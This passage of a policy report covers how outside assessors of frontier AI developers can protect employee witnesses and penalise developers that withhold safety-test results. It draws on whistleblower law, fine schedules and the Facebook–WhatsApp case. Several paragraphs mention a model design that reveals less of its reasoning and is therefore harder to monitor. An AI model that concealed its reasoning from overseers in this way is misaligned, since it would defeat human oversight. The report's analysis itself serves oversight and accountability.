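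If she had moved to London and was not American, even a cooperative agency would probably need months to get her evidence through the British courts. The assessors would do better to spend that time writing several prompts of their own and running each on the same model version. If the best prompt scores 43%, her reasons for choosing the original matter much less. If it scores 58%, the model has crossed the threshold and the claim has failed regardless of her evidence.

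The new test works because the model still exists and the assessors can use it. They have no similar fallback for the novice trial or for months of monitoring, so they should use their limited time and any subpoenas they can get on the people who saw those events.

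## Protecting employees who speak to assessors

The test lead in Seattle could take the assessors' call because her former employer had released her from confidentiality and could no longer dismiss her. Suppose the engineer who wrote memo D-02, which disputes the grading of T-08, still works for the developer. He wants to explain his objection and nobody has told him not to, but he may still choose not to speak.

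One reason is his contract, which has a confidentiality clause that stops him from sharing the company's non-public information, including nearly everything he knows about T-08. If he leaves, the company may also ask him to sign a non-disparagement clause, which bars criticism of the company even if it reveals no secrets. A witness released only from confidentiality could describe how the contractor graded T-08 but might not be free to call the grading careless.

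Employees also have a financial reason not to speak to assessors. Much of the pay at a frontier developer is equity that vests, or becomes the employee's own, over several years, and an employee who loses the job normally loses whatever hasn't vested. If an engineer has $2 million still to vest and thinks an interview raises his chance of dismissal by 5 percentage points, the interview has an expected cost of $100,000. He would also have to pay for legal advice before he knew whether he needed it. Only a few companies do this kind of work, so he may also worry that other employers will hear that he talks to outsiders.

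### The 2024 exit agreements at OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, resigned in April 2024. In May he disclosed that he had refused to sign an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause. He expected the refusal to cost him equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. The confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still applied.

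On 17 May, the news site Vox reported that these agreements permanently barred former staff from criticising the company. People who refused to sign, or signed and broke the terms, risked losing vested equity. The agreements also prohibited signatories from acknowledging that the agreements existed. An assessor who had interviewed former staff a year earlier might have heard no complaints without learning why. Assessors should get the text of every standard employment and exit agreement from the developer, since a witness may not be free to mention it.

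Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision, though Vox then reported that senior leaders, including him, had signed off on it. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual.

On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous reporting and support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks. This was the most contentious request because it would sometimes let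 an employee decide that a risk justified disclosing confidential information.

In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, that the agreements broke federal whistleblower law. AIWI found no public record of any action on the complaint. In a letter to OpenAI that summer, Senator Schatz's office asked who the company's whistleblower channels reported to. Any assessor could usefully ask the same question.

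OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. AIWI objected that the protection may be voluntary rather than legally binding, and that the policy doesn't clearly separate investigations from the company's lawyers, HR department and executives.

Anthropic also dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements. In a January 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, scored companies on whether they had made clear that such terms don't restrict safety whistleblowing. Anthropic got 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and xAI 0.

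These changes removed much of the financial threat to people who had left OpenAI. They did less for current staff, who still needed to know what they could say to an outside assessor.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Balesni and Korbak had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a programme manager.

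The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt of the leak. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. Some of the three had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

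The three believe OpenAI punished them for raising safety concerns or working with outside researchers:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job".
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had permission to discuss a proposal on monitoring with Greenblatt. The three's open letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, as Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports.
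- Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and reported the matter at once when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three dismissed employees had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), the company described "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had discussed in their letter and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI also said that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's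 commitment to safety*. The company told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It had no problem with Wang's email access in itself.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it or which written rule they supposedly broke. The three say they never got a written explanation. The source of The Information's story is also not publicly known, though Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to it. An outsider can't decide between the two accounts on this evidence. The timing doesn't help much, because staff who press for outside scrutiny also tend to have the most contact with outsiders, so they would come under investigation early whether the leak inquiry was genuine or used as a pretext.

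Whichever account is right, the dismissals may discourage other witnesses. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. Wang worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have an interest in saying so, but their worry is reasonable, because D-02's author can't avoid repeating a mistake if nobody will tell him what it was.

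### Why developers try to prevent leaks

Developers have good reasons to control what their staff tell outsiders. An engineer can reveal a model design in a few sentences, and the company can't make it secret again.

People do try to steal these secrets. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that police arrested a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI a few weeks before the company dismissed the three researchers. Attackers have also targeted assessors. METR (2026) disclosed in a security update that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near misses.

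A leak can also make AI less safe. After The Information's story, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused but said he was concerned about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. If a design makes a model both stronger and harder to oversee, a leak that describes it could lead competitors to copy it.

Disappearing messages protect someone whose phone is stolen, and Korbak called them a basic security practice. But they also leave a company investigating a leak with no way to check what its employee sent, so an employee who leaked nothing can't prove it.

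These are good reasons to exclude certain topics and require secure channels, but much weaker reasons to let the developer choose which staff an assessor may question, because an engineer on the approved list can leak a secret as easily as one who isn't. A trusted private route to an assessor might even reduce leaks to the press by giving worried staff another way to raise their concerns.

### Written rules for talking to assessors

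In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Mowshowitz called the clarity and quality of those rules a key early test for the company. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

The rules should first cover what staff may share. Anthropic tells employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architecture. This is much easier to follow than a ban on mishandling "sensitive information", because the employee who wrote D-02 can check a short list of categories before he speaks and see that his memo about grading doesn't fall under any of them.

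Balesni and Korbak worried mainly that new designs would hide more of a model's reasoning. Because of the architecture exclusion, an Anthropic employee with the same worry could not explain it fully to METR. For each excluded topic, the rules should name somebody who can hear about it, such as a cleared government official.

Employees also need to know who counts as an assessor. Greenblatt was at Redwood Research when METR contracted him, and he also discussed his own monitoring proposal with Balesni. An engineer could reasonably have wondered whether a message to him was going to METR's investigator, another organisation's researcher or a campaigner. The developer should give its staff a list of assessors' names, with dates and subjects, and update it when an assessor brings in a contractor.

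The approved channel should store every message on a system that the assessor controls and the employee's managers can't read. An independent person could then check what the employee sent if there is a dispute. METR already blocks staff from sharing documents externally unless somebody has explicitly marked them for it (METR, 2026), and a similar control could stop employees from sending some documents by mistake.

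Finally, somebody has to settle disputes. The security team will naturally give most weight to preventing leaks and an assessor to getting access, so the developer and the assessors could jointly appoint an independent lawyer for a fixed term. An employee who asked the lawyer in advance and followed the answer should be safe from discipline. Before dismissing someone over contact with an assessor, the developer would have to show the lawyer the evidence and give the employee the reason in writing. OpenAI says it is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, so it would lose little by letting an outsider check which ones qualify.

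### What whistleblower law protects

A company can change its own rules, so employees also need protection in law. Before SB 53, California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, explain that it protects employees who report violations of the law to a government agency or within their company. They also wanted protection for employees who report serious dangers that break no law. They advised against limiting such protection to breaches of company policy, because a company could then reduce it by weakening its policies.

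SB 53 now covers some of those dangers. It protects a disclosure if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This broadly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law also protects reports that the developer has broken SB 53. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway, which may be hard for a company that gives only vague reasons.

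However, the protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The author of D-02 probably qualifies, but an infrastructure engineer who noticed an unregistered test in the computing logs probably doesn't. The law also lists who may receive the report: the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a covered role who has authority to investigate. SB 53 would probably protect the author of D-02 if he told the Attorney General that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but probably not if he told METR.

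The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers more people, including former workers, contractors and contractors' staff. Since August 2026, the AI Act has extended the directive's protection to people who report breaches of that Act. The directive lets a company appoint an outside body to run its internal reporting channel, and its preamble mentions auditors as a possibility. A developer could therefore appoint an assessor to receive reports, and the directive would protect staff who used that channel. This is the closest any of these laws comes to covering reports to a private assessor.

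The directive covers only breaches, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. Since the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, ignoring a serious danger would often be a breach. An employee in San Francisco would find it harder to rely on the directive, because each member state applies it through its own law, which its courts might not apply to a job in California.

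The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help more Americans. It would make restrictive non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against protected reports, let whistleblowers go to court instead of arbitration, and provide double back pay plus legal fees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in 2026 AIWI described it as still moving through Congress.

| Does it cover... | California's SB 53 | EU directive, for the AI Act | Proposed US Act, as introduced |
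|---|---|---|---|
| Former employees? | Not expressly | Yes | Apparently yes |
| Contractors? | No, only employees in certain safety roles | Yes, including their staff | Yes, independent contractors |
| Reports to a private assessor? | No | Only if the assessor runs an official reporting channel | Not expressly |
| Dangers that break no law? | Yes, if catastrophic | No, though ignoring a systemic risk may itself be a breach | Yes, if substantial and specific |

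Legislators could close the main gap by adding approved assessors to the list of people who may receive a protected report. Until they do, the developer should put its promise not to retaliate into employment and contractor agreements, so that witnesses can enforce it. Bullock and Arnold also recommend a secure government hotline for AI whistleblowers, which staff could use to report on topics that the developer won't let them discuss with private assessors.

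### Arranging a private interview

Even staff with strong legal rights may not want their manager to know they spoke. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give information to the investigators who examined Altman's conduct after the board tried to remove him. Without a confidential channel, investigators hear mainly from people who don't mind being identified.

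Assessors need to start protecting confidentiality when they decide whom to invite. If they invite only the author of D-02, his manager will know who made any criticism. They should use the evidence register to invite everyone who worked on the bioweapon tests. If twelve people attend, a manager who reads an anonymous remark can't tell which of them made it. When METR published its 2025 sabotage review, it had interviewed only one employee, who therefore had very little anonymity.

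The room where employees speak to assessors should be outside the developer's offices, because badge readers, shared calendars and security cameras can record who attended. A video call from home on a personal device also works. The developer can give all twelve people the same free afternoon without asking who used it, and the assessors can pay any expenses and bill the company for the total. Assessors who work inside the developer will have many useful conversations at their desks, but they need somewhere else for the sensitive ones.

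Nobody from the company should sit in on the interview, including its lawyers, who would normally report back to it. The witness should be able to bring his own lawyer, with the cost covered as it is for former employees. American trade secret law lets someone disclose a secret to a lawyer in confidence to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The objection in D-02 may not involve any violation, so the developer should give everyone written permission to discuss the interview with a lawyer.

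At the start, the assessor reads out the excluded topics. If an answer would touch on one, the witness says so and stops. Suppose the witness who wrote D-02 says that the contractor misread T-08 because the model hides part of its reasoning, but that he isn't allowed to explain how. The assessor writes down the unanswered question and gives it, without the witness's name, to the person cleared to hear about architecture. If a witness accidentally reveals a secret, the assessor seals that part of the notes and tells the independent lawyer.

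The assessor labels the notes with a code instead of the witness's name, stores the list of names separately and lets the witness check any passage that might identify them. The assessor should also warn the witness that a court could order the assessor to hand over the notes, since a promise of complete secrecy might turn out to be false.

Publication can still reveal a witness's identity. Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. The rule keeps rumours out of reports, but OpenAI learns from each request for confirmation that somebody has mentioned the subject. If only three people know about the disputed grading, OpenAI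 also learns roughly who it was. Assessors should therefore look for a document first. In this case, they can make a routine request for the T-08 grading file because the register lists the test. If they still need confirmation, they can ask about several facts at once, including some they found in the files.

The assessors also need to watch for retaliation after the interview. The developer can send the independent lawyer a monthly list of everyone who has left or moved out of its safety teams. The lawyer can review every dismissal on the list, so that a review doesn't reveal who spoke. These checks should continue at least until the next round of pay and equity awards, because a manager can also punish a witness with a poor rating.

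## Penalties for incomplete disclosure

Suppose an employee tells the assessors in a private interview on 15 July, eight days before the release decision, that T-08 crossed the danger threshold in one run of four. In this version of the example, the package the developer delivered on 8 June left T-08 out of both the evidence register and the safety case. The assessors have to correct the record, and somebody has to decide whether to punish the developer.

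### Four kinds of fault

The right penalty depends on why T-08 was missing.

| Fault | How T-08 came to be missing | What would point to this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent omission | A software fault deleted the entry, and a reasonable check missed it | Error logs, and a record of the check |
| Careless omission | Nobody compared the register with the computing logs | No sign of a check that would have taken an afternoon |
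| Knowing omission | A manager saw the result and told staff to leave it out | The manager's message, or the word of someone who received it |
| False statement | The developer told the assessors that every run fell below the threshold, knowing this was untrue | The written answer next to the test result |

Outsiders will often struggle to tell whether a developer omitted results by accident or on purpose, but the pattern of missing entries can help. A software fault should lose good results as well as bad ones. If a fifth of the developer's tests had unwelcome results and four tests went missing from the register at random, all four would be unwelcome only about once in 625 cases (0.2⁴).

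A false statement usually does more damage than a knowing omission, because assessors who get a clear answer to a direct question move on to the next one. It is also easier to prove, because a claim such as "no run crossed the threshold" is either true or false, whereas a developer who omitted evidence can argue that it didn't think the evidence was relevant.

It can be hard to say what a large company "knew". The engineer who ran T-08 knew the result, but the colleague who assembled the package may never have heard of it. A rule that punished only knowing omissions would give managers a reason to keep those two people from sharing information. A better rule would also cover careless omissions and let intent affect the size of the penalty.

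### Completing the record, excluding evidence and delaying the decision

The developer should first have to complete the record, because the assessors need T-08 regardless of why it is missing. A regulator can order this, while a contracted assessor can only ask. If the omission was innocent, completing the record may be enough.

An order to hand over the missing result does nothing to deter a developer that hides results on purpose. If the assessors find T-08 and the developer hands it over, the developer is no worse off than if it had disclosed T-08 in June. If it hid ten results and the assessors found one, the other nine stay hidden. The order should therefore also require a new search of the computing logs, paid for by the developer but carried out by someone it didn't choose.

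American civil courts are tougher. Under Rule 37(c)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that fails to make a disclosure required by Rule 26 normally can't use the missing information or witness at a hearing or trial, unless the failure was substantially justified or harmless. If a company produces a new expert report a week before trial, the judge can exclude it.

Exclusion works as a penalty because a party normally wants to use its own evidence. It could also work in a safety review. If a developer submitted a previously undisclosed test on 20 July that made the model look safe, the assessors would have three days to check it and could refuse to count it.

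Excluding T-08 would be useless as a penalty, because the developer left the test out precisely so that no one would rely on it. The decision-maker would also have to ignore a warning that the model might help somebody build a biological weapon.

Under Rule 37(c)(1), judges can also make a party pay the costs caused by its failure to disclose, tell the jury about the failure, treat certain facts as established or, in serious cases, dismiss a claim. A safety review could use a milder penalty and exclude the favourable evidence that the missing result would have qualified. In T-07, the model scored below the threshold with ordinary prompting. A developer that hid T-08 could not rely on T-07 until the assessors had examined both.

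Delay is a stronger sanction because it can be expensive for a developer. If the assessors get a fresh 45 days from 15 July, the decision moves from 23 July to 29 August. At an assumed cost of $5 million a day, the 37-day delay would cost the developer $185 million. The assessors need the time whether or not the omission was deliberate, so nobody has to prove intent first. But restarting the full period over a minor omission would be excessive, and a few extra days would be enough if the missing test duplicated another.

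Delaying or refusing a release requires someone with the authority to block it, and the three American state laws on frontier models do not make release depend on a regulator's approval of a safety case. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. According to the bill text from the New York State Senate, however, this statement need only identify the company, its offices, its owners and its contacts, plus anything else the state's new oversight office requires, so a developer could file a complete statement while hiding T-08.

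The European Commission can go further and, under Article 93 of the AI Act, ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply. These powers would be useful if T-08 came to light after release, when it is too late to delay the decision.

Contracted assessors can't delay anything, but they can often give public notice. A statement such as "the developer did not disclose a test that crossed its danger threshold, and we learned of it from an employee" would embarrass the developer, and customers and other assessors could act on it. The Illinois law requires something similar, because the audit report must describe material deviations from the law's framework section and developers must publish the report in redacted form.

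The damage from bad publicity is unpredictable, however. Coverage depends partly on what else is in the news, so a careless omission in a quiet month might get more attention than a deliberate one during an election. A company that sells mainly to other businesses also has more to lose from a warning about dishonesty than one with millions of casual users who will never read an audit report.

### What the AI laws punish

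The European Union has the highest fines for AI developers that withhold evidence. The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *Article 101*, the Commission's official copy of the AI Act provision as of July 2026. The 3% limit is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million, which include the largest developers.

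The provision covers information that is "incorrect, incomplete or misleading", wording that fits the omission of a test well. It also covers ignoring a request for information and refusing access to a model for an evaluation. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so it can't fine a developer for an innocent omission. The developer can respond to preliminary findings before any fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

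California, New York and Illinois punish nearly the same things as one another, for much less money.

| Law | Faults that matter for disclosure | Highest fine | When honest mistakes are excused | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information; ignoring a request; refusing model access | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | If the developer was not even negligent | The Commission, since August 2026 |
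| California SB 53 | Inadequate required documents; materially false or misleading statements; unreported incidents; breaking the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation | If a statement was in good faith and reasonable | The Attorney General, since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in California | The Attorney General, from January 2027 |
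| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus failing to have the annual audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in California | The Attorney General; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the Californian law in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, shows how the state might treat T-08. Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it conducted under its framework, and their results. If the framework called for testing after extra training, a report that left out T-08 would probably not comply. If T-08 was an experiment outside the framework, the state would have to argue that leaving it out made the report misleading.

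The exception for honest mistakes covers only statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that sincerely said "no run crossed the threshold" without checking could still be fined. The exception applies only to the ban on false statements. On its face, it doesn't excuse an incomplete required report, although the fine has to reflect how severe the violation was.

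None of the state laws has a separate penalty for misleading an auditor. But their bans on false statements aren't limited to public statements, so a lie to an assessor about a catastrophic risk could well violate them. Staying silent is safer for the developer than lying. If an assessor never asks about tests run after extra training and nobody mentions T-08, the state may have no false statement to penalize.

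The bans on false statements about catastrophic risk apply to every frontier developer, but the main fines apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. A start-up that trained a frontier model and lied about T-08 would break the law but not be liable for those fines.

A developer can increase its exposure to penalties by making promises. Kodama and Chen point out that the commitments in a developer's published framework are legally binding in California. If the framework promises assessors a register of every test, leaving out T-08 breaks the law, even though SB 53 itself doesn't require a register. The drawback is that a cautious lawyer may advise the company to promise less.

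The EU AI Act already sets fines for anyone who misleads certain outside assessors. According to *CHAPTER XII*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act's penalty provisions, supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to a "notified body" can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or, for a company, 1% of turnover if that is higher. Notified bodies are organisations, often private, that check certain high-risk AI products. The same approach could cover assessors of frontier models, but Article 101 refers to the Commission's own requests for information.

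California legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that New York made the same cut to its maximum fine for a first violation, and lowered the maximum for later ones from $30 million to $3 million.

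New York and Illinois also set a penalty of $1,000 for each day a developer fails to correct false information in its disclosure statement about owners and contacts. The amount is trivial, but a penalty that grows until the developer corrects the mistake is a good design. It would be more useful for a missing safety test than for an out-of-date address.

An assessor who has been misled can't enforce any of these fines. In all three states, only the Attorney General can sue for them. Illinois expressly rules out private lawsuits over violations, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York does too.

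Hardly any enforcement practice exists so far. New York cannot yet impose fines, California's law has been in force for less than a year, and the Commission gained its power to fine AI developers only in August. The best evidence on how regulators treat a misleading answer comes from an older merger law.

### Facebook's answer about WhatsApp

In 2014, Facebook asked the European Commission to approve its purchase of WhatsApp. The Commission wanted to know whether Facebook could combine its data on users of the two services. Facebook said, both in its application and in reply to a request for information, that it could not reliably match users' accounts automatically. The Commission approved the deal that October.

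In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) reports that this matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. Facebook also knew that the question mattered to the review of the takeover. The Commission concluded that the company had been "at least negligent", so it could impose a fine without proving a deliberate lie.

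Facebook committed two infringements, one for each misleading answer. It admitted them after the Commission sent formal objections, and it waived its rights to see the file and have a hearing. The Commission reduced the fine for this cooperation. The case still took five months from the objections to the fine, so the first fines under the AI Act are unlikely to come quickly.

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *European Commission Fines Facebook €110 Million for Providing Misleading Information* (2017), wrote that the €110 million fine dwarfed the few earlier penalties for similar conduct. It was also the first such fine under the 2004 merger rules. But the news site Rappler put the fine at about $120 million and the price of WhatsApp at $19 billion, so the fine was only about 0.6% of the price. Kobie, in *Facebook fined €110m over WhatsApp data sharing claims*, reported that the fine was less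 than half the legal maximum, which was 1% of Facebook's turnover.

The comparison with the price exaggerates how much Facebook gained from its false answers, which may have been little more than an easier review. The Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts, and had decided that the merger would still not harm competition. It therefore left its approval in place.

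A company in Facebook's position wouldn't have known that beforehand, though. If it expected a 50% chance of getting caught and a fine of $120 million, the expected cost of a misleading answer would be $60 million, or about 0.3% of the purchase price. Avoiding even a small risk of losing the deal could easily be worth more than that.

Nearly two years after the approval, WhatsApp announced a feature that its parent had said it couldn't reliably build, and the Commission then acted. That sequence should worry anyone designing a safety review, because a developer that hides a dangerous capability has no reason to announce it later, and the first public sign might be an attack.

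### When hiding a result pays

Suppose hiding T-08 is worth $200 million to a developer, perhaps because disclosing it would mean months of extra work on safeguards. Suppose also that assessors or regulators detect 10% of hidden results. A developer that cares only about money will hide the result unless the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds $200 million, so the fine has to exceed $2 billion.

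The table applies this to a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, assuming that everyone caught pays the maximum.

| Maximum fine | Expected cost at 10% detection | At 20% | At 50% | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois) | $100,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | Impossible |
| $3 million (a later violation in New York or Illinois) | $300,000 | $600,000 | $1.5 million | Impossible |
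| $400 million (1% of turnover, as in EU merger cases) | $40 million | $80 million | $200 million | Over 50% |
| $1.2 billion (3% of turnover, as in the AI Act) | $120 million | $240 million | $600 million | About 17% |

The $1 million fine would not deter the developer, however likely detection was. It equals about 13 minutes of the developer's turnover, and even a company certain to pay it would come out $199 million ahead. Restoring the original $10 million maximum would not be enough to deter it either. A prosecutor might try to treat each misleading sentence as a separate violation, but at $1 million each, it would take more than 2,000 violations to exceed $2 billion.

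The AI Act's maximum penalty doesn't deter the developer at a 10% chance of detection, because the expected cost is only $120 million. At 20% the expected cost is $240 million, and hiding T-08 no longer pays. If the Commission charged half the maximum, which is more than it charged Facebook, the penalty would deter the developer only if the chance of detection exceeded one in three.

These figures include only the fine. A company caught hiding a bioweapons result would probably lose customers and face lawsuits, and many employees would refuse to help hide it whatever the expected profit. For a company that sells to governments, the loss of trust alone could cost far more than $1 million. The state fines may therefore be more useful for starting an official case and establishing the facts than for the money.

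The table assumes that the developer keeps its $200 million even when caught, as Facebook kept WhatsApp. But if the assessors find T-08 before the decision, the developer loses that gain as well. With a 15% chance of early detection and a $1.2 billion fine, withholding T-08 brings an expected gain of $170 million (85% of $200 million) against an expected fine of $180 million, so the developer does better to disclose it. With a $1 million fine, the chance of early detection would have to exceed 99% for disclosure to be the better choice.

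Better access can raise the chance of detection quite cheaply. Suppose assessors can compare the register with the computing logs, interview staff in private and check a sample of the original records. If each method has an independent 10% chance of exposing T-08, the three together have about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³). The expected cost of a $1.2 billion fine then rises from $120 million to about $325 million, without any change in the law on fines. In practice the methods would not be fully independent, since a developer careful enough to relabel a computing job may also be careful about who knows why.

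Access and penalties therefore depend on each other, because no fine will deter a developer that nobody can catch, and without a penalty, even a developer whose assessors have good access can hide results and hand over only those they find. Penalties also protect access. A dishonest developer will refuse to open its computing logs if the penalty for refusing is smaller than the penalty for being caught with a hidden test. Article 101 sensibly applies the same maximum fine to refusing access to a model and to giving misleading information.

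### Personal liability for certifiers and for misleading an assessor

Shareholders pay a company's fine, often years after the managers responsible have collected their bonuses. Personal liability changes what a manager stands to lose by approving a package without T-08.

Financial reporting has well-developed rules of this kind. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' periodic reports. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules can get up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the false certification was wilful. Rules made under the Act also forbid officers and directors from misleading the company's auditor.

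British company law comes even closer to what a safety review needs. Under section 418 of the Companies Act 2006, the directors' report must normally state that, as far as each director knows, the auditor has all the relevant audit information. Each director must also have taken the steps they ought to have taken to find that information. Section 501 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give the auditor a materially false or misleading answer when the auditor was entitled to the information.

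An AI version could require the head of safety to sign a statement that nobody working on the safety case knows of a relevant test missing from the register. The signature would mean little unless the head of safety had tried to find out, so the rule should list the minimum checks, such as comparing the register with the computing logs and getting written confirmation from each test lead. Signing without doing these checks would be reckless, but a head of safety who did them and still missed T-08 would not be penalised.

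According to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the lead auditor must sign the audit report to certify its results, but nobody at the developer has to certify that the auditor received everything. This is partly backwards, because the auditor has to vouch for conclusions drawn from files that somebody else selected.

Existing criminal law covers some lies. Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency, such as an employee who lies to the Federal Trade Commission about T-08, can go to prison for up to five years. Lying to a private assessor doesn't normally carry that risk unless the lie is part of a fraud or reaches an agency through the assessor's report. Giving approved assessors the same protection against lies would require a statute.

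The main danger is that the wrong person takes the blame. Managers may arrange not to hear bad news before they sign, or may get a junior employee to sign for them. The law should therefore name a senior role as the signatory and also cover anyone who knowingly gives the signatory false information. It should not punish a person for failing to predict how a model would behave. The certificate concerns what evidence exists, which a company can check, while the review is supposed to settle whether the model is safe.

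### Less testing, less candour and more paperwork

Harsh penalties could make disclosure worse. A developer that faces a $1.2 billion fine for leaving something out may send the assessors a hundred thousand files and let them look for T-08. Its lawyers may also rewrite every answer until it contains almost no information. A duty to keep an index reduces the problem if the developer is penalized for leaving a test off the register rather than for failing to hand over every document. Burying T-08 among irrelevant files should then count as a failure to disclose it.

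A more serious risk is that developers will test less, because they can't be penalized for hiding a result they never produced. Ziosi and colleagues explain that SB 53 is meant to generate more evidence about AI risks, so a penalty that discouraged testing would work against the law's purpose. But the penalty applies only to concealment, so a developer that runs T-08 and discloses the result pays nothing, though it may have to delay the release. That possible delay is a reason to avoid the test however small the fine is, so requiring the minimum set of tests proposed earlier is a better remedy than lowering the fine.

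The hardest objection to answer is that penalties could discourage candour. In METR's 2025 review, Anthropic corrected an answer about training after a follow-up question. If that correction had exposed the company to a large fine, its lawyers might have told the researchers to stand by the original answer or to reply only in writing, which would have left the assessors with a worse record.

A safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish someone who meets set conditions, would reduce this risk. The American aviation regulator has used one for decades, giving up some penalties in return for information it would probably never have received otherwise. A pilot who breaks a rule can report it within ten days to a system run by NASA. If the breach wasn't deliberate or criminal, didn't involve an accident and meets the programme's other conditions, the regulator will not fine the pilot or suspend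 their licence, even if it learns of the breach some other way.

The AI laws contain only parts of this. All three states let developers amend an incident report when they learn more, but amending it doesn't guarantee that they will avoid a fine. The good-faith exception protects the original statement if it was reasonable, so a careless developer has a reason to keep quiet once it discovers its mistake.

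A safe harbour for safety cases should remove the fine for an innocent or careless omission if the developer meets four conditions:

- It reports the omission within two working days of discovering it.
- It hands over the missing evidence in full and explains how the omission happened.
- It searches for similar omissions.
- It acts before the assessors ask for the records that would expose the problem.

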